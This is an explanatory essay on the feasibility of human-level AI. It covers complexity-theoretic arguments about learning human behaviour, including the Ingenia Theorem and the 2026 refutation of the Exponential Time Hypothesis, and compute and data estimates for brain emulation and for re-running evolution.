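Guerzhoy thinks a reduction to the real problem is conceivable, and he does not claim that learning human behaviour is easy. The reduction would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution described only in words. Someone might try to avoid this requirement by proving that human behaviour is almost arbitrary in some relevant sense. Guerzhoy would find such a proof very interesting, but the paper does not contain one.

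Another way to repair the proof would be to look for a hard problem inside the human data. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps some of their behaviour consists of the inputs and outputs of procedures that no learner could work out. However, people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. The procedure may be easy to learn if the data include the written steps, but otherwise the task may be hopeless for an uninteresting reason. For example, no learner can predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret list of random numbers, but nobody would take this as a limit on AI. The procedures people follow may also all be known already, or close to known ones, and a learner would have a much easier task if its data included the Python code for them. This repair would therefore have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both hard to learn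 and worth learning.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other, but a method whose assumptions suit a particular problem can do very well on it. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across a whole picture, which suits natural images. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right assumptions for human behaviour, but a proof of intractability would have to show that no assumptions available to an engineer would work, which seems much harder than showing that a blind search fails.

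### The assumption behind the theorem

Even as a theorem about arbitrary distributions, the result is a conditional bound. The solver in the reduction samples at random and has a small chance of error, and Hirahara's reductions are randomised too. A contradiction therefore arises only if no randomised method with a small chance of error can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Like P ≠ NP, this assumption is unproven, and it is at least as strong because methods without randomness are a special case of randomised ones.

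The size limit matters as well. If M could return a program longer than k, it might also beat chance in the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and we could no longer use its success to tell the cases apart. Hirahara places the result between "proper" learning, in which the learner's answer must have a prescribed form, and "improper" learning, in which any efficient program will do. He describes it as only somewhat close to improper learning. Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as Ingenia's available memory and note that buying more just gives a larger K. But the reduction concerns a tight limit, where the program must be close to the shortest that works, and an engineer with plenty of spare memory faces an easier problem.

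The theorem could be true even in a world where general learning is fast. Nanashima's *Learning in Heuristica and Pessiland* (2023) studies learning in two hypothetical worlds that have not been ruled out. In one of them, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hirahara and Nanashima have since constructed a feasible counterpart of Solomonoff induction that would work there. It predicts the output of any unknown process that takes t steps, even one that uses random numbers, in time polynomial in t. Their proof assumes that computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a set time, is easy on average.

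In Heuristica, the Ingenia Theorem would hold, but a single fast method could still learn to predict people if brains are processes of this kind. Both can be true because the fast method need not stay within the size limit. Few researchers expect our world to be Heuristica, since secure encryption requires problems that are hard on typical instances, but proving that it isn't would be a major breakthrough.

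What computers can do in practice also depends more on typical instances than on the formal question of whether P = NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that AI and other advances had already brought most of the good consequences of P = NP, although the mathematical problem remained unsolved.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

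Even if the assumption above is true, NP-hardness implies only that the time eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. This is weaker than van Rooij and colleagues' claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity would "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources". For example, n^(log2 log2 n) eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but for n = 1,000 it is only about 10^10 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. By comparison, 2^n would be about 10^301 steps.

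Until October 2026, researchers who wanted to infer exponential running time from NP-hardness usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Reductions that do not enlarge a problem much then extend this exponential lower bound to other problems.

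The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. A month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

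OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps, times a polynomial. The exponent shrinks relative to n, but extremely slowly. If the constant factor hidden by the O is ignored and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent still equals n when n is 65,536, and it falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77.

For the Ingenia Theorem, the refutation removes the usual reason to expect exponential growth, but it does not make learning faster. Computational Complexity stresses that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT and its relatives with longer conditions, not every problem in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A lower bound that researchers derived from the hypothesis may also be correct for some other reason. Perfect-vs-Chance could therefore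 still take exponential time in the worst case, but the hypothesis can no longer support that claim. P versus NP remains open, so the theorem's own assumption is unaffected.

The result has no practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A change in how running time grows can therefore make no difference to any problem that anyone will ever solve. Similarly, for AI-by-Learning, even a proof that human behaviour becomes intractable to learn as n increases would not show whether the difficulty begins below or far above the complexity of the situations people actually face.

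## How much computation and data would mind uploading need?

Complexity theory can describe how fast a problem gets harder as it grows, but it has not produced an estimate of how many operations a human mind requires. Mind uploading looks like a more promising basis for an estimate, because the brain already exists and researchers can count its parts. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. But published figures for running a brain on a computer range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, mainly because nobody knows which details a copy has to include. Computing power may not be the main obstacle, since researchers also lack much of the data that even a simple model of a mammal's brain would need.

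### Scanning a brain and knowing its rules

Uploading a mind requires scanning a particular brain finely enough to record the neurons, the synapses and anything else that matters. It also requires finding the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, such as how a neuron's voltage responds to incoming signals. A computer can then start from the scan and apply the rules repeatedly.

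In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that emulating a brain does not require understanding how its parts add up to thought. Similarly, a software emulator of an old computer reproduces the machine's processor and memory, so it can run any of the old programs, including ones the emulator's author has never read. It can leave out the electrical currents inside the chips, because small changes in a current do not change the bits.

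A system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation if its large-scale behaviour is insensitive to the details below some level. A model can then replace those details with a summary. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so predicting them in full requires simulating the smallest swirls. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that uploading would be infeasible if brains were like that. They think a cut-off probably exists, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple formula for the effect of a signal might replace the chemistry behind it. But they cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision, so small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour.

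### What each level of detail costs

The roadmap describes eleven possible levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions. Sandberg and Bostrom give both memory and speed requirements for eight of them. All the figures are for a human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
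| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion currents in each small section of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

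A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its output fibre. Each speed is a product of three numbers: how many things the model tracks, how many operations it takes to update one of them, and how many updates it makes per second. At level 5, for example, the model divides the neurons into 10^15 small sections, or compartments, and spends 1,000 operations on each of them 10,000 times a second:

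10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

The entry for level 4 seems to be too low by a factor of ten. Its inputs are 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 rather than 10^18. This difference matters little in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude. At level 10, a computer running at 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 3 × 10^17 years to simulate one second of thought.

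Emulating a brain at a deeper level in the table takes more computation but less understanding of how the brain works. A modeller at level 3 has to know what groups of neurons do together, which is complicated and mostly unknown. At level 10 the rules are ordinary mechanics, but they have to be applied to 10^25 molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations might have to run at a deeper level than later ones, because nobody would yet know which details to leave out.

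They also asked the workshop's participants which level uploading would require. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two people thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence because it was informal and only included people who had come to a workshop on brain emulation. Even the consensus range spans seven orders of magnitude.

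### Matching what the brain can do

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a program to perform every cognitive task a brain can perform. Such a program does not have to be a copy of anyone, so this estimate is closer to the question about AGI than an estimate for mind uploading is. Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and compared four methods of making the estimate.

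The mechanistic method, which gets the most weight, adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling. What happens inside a neuron can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that sends the right signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

The main part of the calculation is

synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × operations per spike.

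Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is harder to measure, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. Many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mostly because of the energy that spikes require. By one calculation, if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

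The effect of a spike might take only one operation to model. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent this as a single addition. The result is

The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 1 = 10^15 FLOP/s.

Real synapses are more complicated. Their effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one estimate that Carlsmith discusses allows 40 operations to model this alone. With 100 operations per spike, the high end becomes 10^17.

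The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Simple formulas for this take about 10 operations per neuron per millisecond, or 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the ion currents behind a spike, take about 1,000 operations, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats 10^17 as a high-end figure for firing, partly because many of the neuroscientists who have a view seem to think these equations are more detailed than the task requires.

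Learning also requires computation, because the strengths of synapses change with experience. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change them. If it resembles the standard method for training artificial neural networks, learning roughly doubles the computation, since the computer makes one pass through the network to produce an answer and a second, similarly demanding pass to correct the strengths. More elaborate rules would need far more computation, but Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain uses them. Slow changes such as the growth of new neurons add very little, because they are so rare compared with spikes. The mechanistic method gives an overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

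The roadmap's level 4 also models individual neurons and spikes, yet its inputs give 10^19 FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much as the simple count with the same number of synapses. Most of the difference arises because the roadmap updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith counts only the arrivals, which average at most one a second. The remaining factor of 10 comes from the number of operations per update. So compute estimates for two models with almost the same biological content can differ by four orders of magnitude because of how the models are programmed.

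The functional method takes the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain, which machines can already do, and scales it up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the work of the retina takes 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may be quite unlike the rest of the brain. The communication method estimates how much traffic the brain's connections carry and assumes that the brain has the same ratio of traffic to calculation as existing computers. AI Impacts used it to get about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check this figure in detail. The remaining method uses the brain's energy supply.

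Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. Forecasters later used the 10^15 figure to estimate how much compute training would need. However, Carlsmith was estimating the compute needed to run the system, and assumed that the right software already exists.

The hardware for it has been available for some time. In 2020, a chip that performed about 10^14 FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000, so a million dollars bought about 10^16 FLOP/s. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, which was a hundred times too optimistic. Their forecast based on the trend for ordinary computers was too cautious, since it put even 10^15 FLOP/s for that price as late as 2023.

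### What a 20-watt brain can compute

Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is a result about heat and information. A device that erases one bit at temperature T must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules.

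The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second. Carlsmith cites a higher published figure, 1.6 × 10^22, which assumes a smaller energy per bit.

This ceiling on what the brain does is much closer to a proved bound than anything in the roadmap, because it depends on physics and a power measurement instead of guesses about neurons. An emulation could need less, since the brain may erase far fewer bits than its energy would allow. Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the physical minimum. Dividing the ceiling by these factors leaves about 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits a second. These numbers happen to fall inside the mechanistic range, although erasing a bit and multiplying two numbers are different operations.

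An emulation could need more computation than the energy limit suggests. A program could match the brain within that limit only if it used its operations about as efficiently as the brain does, and a detailed simulation does not. Simulating a light switch atom by atom would take an enormous amount of computation, although the switch stores just one bit. Similarly, the roadmap's figure for level 6, 10^25 FLOP/s, is more than a thousand times the maximum number of bits the brain could erase per second. Most of that computation would go into tracking chemistry. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain's performance is unlikely to take more computation than the energy limit suggests, but does not consider the argument conclusive.

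### From worm to human

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives a more recent estimate, which counts the operations in two fairly simple types of model. The simpler type treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each, and lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The table combines these results with the figures on the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that runs most AI systems.

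| Animal | Neurons | Speed (FLOP/s) | Working memory | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | One GPU is enough | One GPU is enough | Complete, in about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | One GPU is enough | One GPU is enough | Complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 5–10 × 10^15 | 1–2 terabytes | 1 cubic millimetre out of 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 10^19 | 1–3 petabytes | 1 cubic millimetre out of 1–1.5 million |

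These figures are uncertain even for a fixed type of model. For the mouse, the report gives a total of about 10^14 FLOP/s, based on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, but the website's figure is 50 to 100 times higher. Synapses could account for the gap. A mouse brain has about 2 × 10^11 synapses, and updating each one every 0.1 milliseconds, with three operations per update, would take about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

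The computation estimated for a human brain is within reach of the largest AI computers. Zanichelli and colleagues note that xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 GPUs could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, ten times the requirement. In 2024 another team ran a brain model of roughly human size on 14,000 GPUs to test feasibility. The model used simplified neurons and didn't behave like a person.

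Memory and communication are tighter constraints than computing speed. One of the best GPUs of 2025 could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain by the report's lower figure, but it held only 288 gigabytes, so storing the state of the model would take four to seven of them. When a model is spread over many chips, each chip also has to send its spikes to the others, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. Peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Over ten years, computing speed would grow about 240-fold at that rate and link speed about 5-fold.

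An emulation could reduce computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith's count assumes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that this would lower the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, though the gain shrinks when many neurons fire at once. Few brain simulation programs support this method yet. Running the human model at a hundredth of normal speed would also cut its requirement from 10^19 FLOP/s to 10^17, but it would need just as much memory because the number of neurons and synapses stays the same.

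Both types of model leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie long-term memory, so the resulting emulations could not form new memories. An emulated person who could not learn would not be an AGI in any useful sense. The models also omit the brain's non-neuronal cells and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Nobody has therefore shown that the figure of 10^19 is enough for uploading, and it is not a minimum either, because better programming could reduce it.

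Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the roadmap's range of storage estimates, which ends at 1.12 × 10^28 bits. That figure is probably a mistake, because its inputs (10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment) multiply to about 1.1 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes.

### The missing data

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. The clearest example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons whose connections biologists mapped in 1986. An ordinary GPU can easily run a model of its nervous system, so computing power is no longer the obstacle. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025 there were models with simulated bodies that reproduced particular behaviours, but still no complete emulation.

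One part of mind uploading is mapping the brain's wiring. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so participants in the 2007 workshop thought a scan would have to resolve details of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Researchers achieve this resolution by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors.

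The cost of this work has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. Mammal brains are also harder to map than fish brains because their neurons are larger and more intricate. Correcting the local branches of a single large neuron in the mouse cortex takes a person about 40 hours. One recent AI system reportedly speeds up this correction 84-fold, which would cut the time to about half an hour, but its developers tested it on high-quality images, and others have yet to show that it works as well on other images.

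The raw images take up far more space than the finished model. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction, a human brain contains 1 to 1.4 × 10^21 small cubes. Storing one byte for each takes 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, and storing two takes twice that, which is why the report and its website give different totals. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and all the world's digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, leaving roughly 10 to 20 exabytes, which the largest data centres could plausibly hold. To finish the scan in a year, the microscopes would have to send about 600 terabits a second before compression, or about 5 after. Google has reported up to 13,000 terabits a second inside one of its data centres. The scan would therefore be very expensive, but it doesn't run into a physical limit.

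Finding the rules may be harder. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but mostly doesn't show how strong the connections are, which chemicals they use, or how easily each neuron fires. Researchers can try to infer these properties by recording a living brain. No method yet records more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch every spike. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million cortical neurons, slightly over 1% of the brain. Comparable recordings from a whole human brain would require an impossible number of implants.

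More recordings of the same sort might not settle the matter, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both, and the only way to find out is to switch one of them off. This is possible in worms, flies and fish. For larger brains, researchers hope to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply that relationship to a scan. There is some evidence that this can work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

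Uploading still involves some search for an intelligent program, because somebody has to adjust the model's unknown settings until it behaves like the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say this fitting could take a lot of computation, but decline to estimate how much because it depends on the model, the data and the method. So although there is a rough figure for the computation needed to run an upload, there is none for the total needed to make one.

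### Is any of these figures a floor?

Carlsmith compares the question to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists to learn from. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, the builder knows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do, because nobody has studied the limits of bridge-building. An estimate based on the brain is similar but somewhat weaker, as if the old bridge were made of steel and the builder had to guess how many bricks could replace it.

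The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If so, the minimum computation needed for those tasks would not be far below what the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate this. Proving it would require showing that no possible program could do such a task with much less computation, and complexity theory has hardly any lower bounds of that kind.

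Uploading also aims at more than AGI requires. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one. This makes it a failed copy of the writer, but it might still be an adequate general intelligence, because a machine can be good at every cognitive task without having a particular person's memories. A lower bound on the computation and data needed to emulate a person would therefore not apply to AGI.

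The kind of counting argument that gives the floor for sorting could in principle also give a minimum for copying a particular person. If people's memories can differ in 2^N ways that affect what they say and do, then no scheme can store every possible person's memories in fewer than N bits. One estimate of N, listed by Sandberg and Bostrom, comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who inferred from memory experiments in 1986 that people retain about 2 bits per waking second, or 1.5 × 10^9 bits over a lifetime. That is under 200 megabytes and close to Turing's guess for the imitation game. The counting argument is sound, but the value of N is an estimate, and the same list includes one of 10^20 bits, for storing every nerve impulse of a lifetime. An AGI would not need a particular person's memories in any case.

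The level of detail that a brain model needs is easier to investigate. Researchers can compare effects on single neurons with effects on the whole person for other drugs and for brain damage, as well as for alcohol. If a drug shifts the properties of neurons by a few per cent and its users notice nothing, a model with errors of that kind and size would probably be good enough. If a tiny dose of a drug transforms a person's mood, a model has to include whatever the drug acts on. Many psychiatric and recreational drugs work by altering neuromodulators, which counts against models that leave neuromodulators out.

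Noise in the brain supports the more optimistic side. When a spike reaches a synapse, it triggers the release of neurotransmitter only some of the time, and at some synapses less than one time in ten. People think well enough despite this, so their thinking cannot depend on exactly which spikes get through. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from the original.

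However, giving someone a drug tests only the changes that the drug causes. Alcohol affects neurons throughout the brain in similar ways, while the errors in a scan might be random and cancel out, or might all fall on one rare type of cell that no known drug affects. Brain damage is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since a small stroke in one place can destroy a person's speech while a larger one elsewhere may go unnoticed. The test also measures how accurate a model has to be, which is only loosely connected to how much computation it needs. For example, neuromodulators may be essential to behaviour but add little computation, because they act slowly.

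A more direct test would be to build the most detailed model possible of a small animal, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour changes. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a similar test in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues now recommend collecting complete data on worms, flies and young zebrafish for much the same purpose. If a model reproduced the animal's behaviour, it would show for the first time that some level of detail is enough for a whole brain, though a human brain might need more. The level at which the model failed would be a limit only on that way of simplifying it, since a program built on different principles might work with less detail.

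## How much computation would it take to re-run evolution?

Unlike uploading, re-running evolution would use most of its computation to find an intelligent program. One influential estimate puts the total at 10^41 FLOP. A computer running at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the theoretical speed of the largest AI clusters of 2025, would take about 30 trillion years to do that much computation. The estimate could be far too high, because evolution was an inefficient way to find intelligence, or far too low, because nobody knows how much luck it took for intelligence to evolve on Earth.

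### Counting a billion years of neurons

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of intelligence in one year. In simulated evolution, testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation. Testing a candidate brain means letting it develop, learn and act, so Shulman and Bostrom counted the neurons a computer would have to simulate rather than the creatures.

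They left out everything before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Engineers can run their computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. This removes most of the organisms that have ever lived from the calculation. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, but only about 10^19 insects.

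Insects have most of the neurons in this count. If all 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Early humans hardly affect the total, because there were fewer than 10^7 of them with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

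To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP/s per neuron).

The total computation is the required speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same total.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
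|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end should be 10^34. They say that abstract models save two or three orders of magnitude compared with the simple neuron, and subtracting three orders from 10^37 gives 10^34. Subtracting them twice would give 10^31, but this explanation for the error is only a guess.

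The error affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that another century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would just reach the original low end of 10^31 FLOP/s. It would fall short of the corrected low end by a factor of a thousand, so the correction supports their conclusion.

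### Cotra's total

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared several biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology as a guide to what training might need. Evolution gives the largest. The calculation is

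10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate covers the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, rounded down. The computation per second is based on nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at a time. Cotra takes 10^21 and assumes that each performs 10^4 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per second for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. That gives 10^25 FLOP/s for all nematodes, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s performed by today's seven billion people at about 10^15 FLOP/s each. But for most of the period there were no people, so Cotra treats the typical ancestor as something like a nematode.

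Cotra's total is close to the bottom of the range that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply, but the agreement is partly accidental. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figures amount to 3 × 10^23 neurons at about 33 FLOP/s each. Applying the same 33 FLOP/s to Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons over a full billion years would give 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times more. Simulating those neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations instead would put the total more than six orders of magnitude above Cotra's. As with uploading, the answer depends mostly on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be.

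### How much could a better search save?

Natural selection favors intelligence only where it helps animals reproduce. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so in many environments a cleverer animal leaves fewer offspring. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of selection's power also goes toward unrelated traits, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

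An engineer could avoid much of this by breeding programs for their scores on intelligence tests that gradually become harder. When a population got stuck on a mediocre design, the engineer could notice and widen the search. The tests could also be short, whereas the calculation above assumes that the computer simulates every animal's brain for its whole life. Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depends on how many their habitat can feed, and that this is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can be struck by lightning.

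Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they found no basis for choosing among these figures. The savings would reduce 3 × 10^41 FLOP to 3 × 10^36, 3 × 10^31 or 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The smallest of these computations would take the 2012 supercomputer three seconds.

Existing AI systems provide some evidence that machine learning can need far less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By Cotra's figures, animal brains together performed that much computation every hundredth of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. A commenter in the online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*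 dismissed the evolution figure altogether, because people relying on it would not have predicted the success of deep learning. But StarCraft tests a narrow set of abilities, and the reduction in computation for general intelligence could be much smaller.

Cotra expects engineers to do better than evolution but leaves the central estimate at 10^41, with a long tail towards lower values. Cotra calls leaving it unchanged "an easy fudge", done partly to keep the analysis simple and partly to compensate for work the calculation omits, such as the evolution of the cells that preceded neurons. For the smallest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

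### The cost of a simulated world

Re-running evolution would require simulating the environment as well as the brains that evolve in it. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects the objections to Cotra's figure, including this one from the researcher Nuño Sempere. Sempere considered two existing simulations as possible guides to how much computation the environment would need. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one model of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running such hardware for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with Cotra's 10^41.

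However, neither simulation could support 10^21 animals. Minecraft shows a few players a small area at a time, and a weather model contains no food or predators. Defenders of Cotra's figure have suggested a larger allowance of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, which would increase the total by less than half. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square of ten metres by ten would get about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, comparable to a graphics card. That might be enough for large animals, but dividing the whole allowance among 10^21 worms would give each worm only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving each worm a detailed environment at 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP.

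*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* contains a more radical version of the objection. Within one lifetime, an animal becomes more capable through its brain's activity, so counting only neurons makes sense. Evolution changes DNA instead, and whether a piece of DNA spreads depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Neurons are then no more special than the heart or the weather, and a true upper bound would have to include every molecule. The post assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, one operation per atom per second, and 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^60 FLOP, as Ahuja and Schmidt note, although the post prints 10^70.

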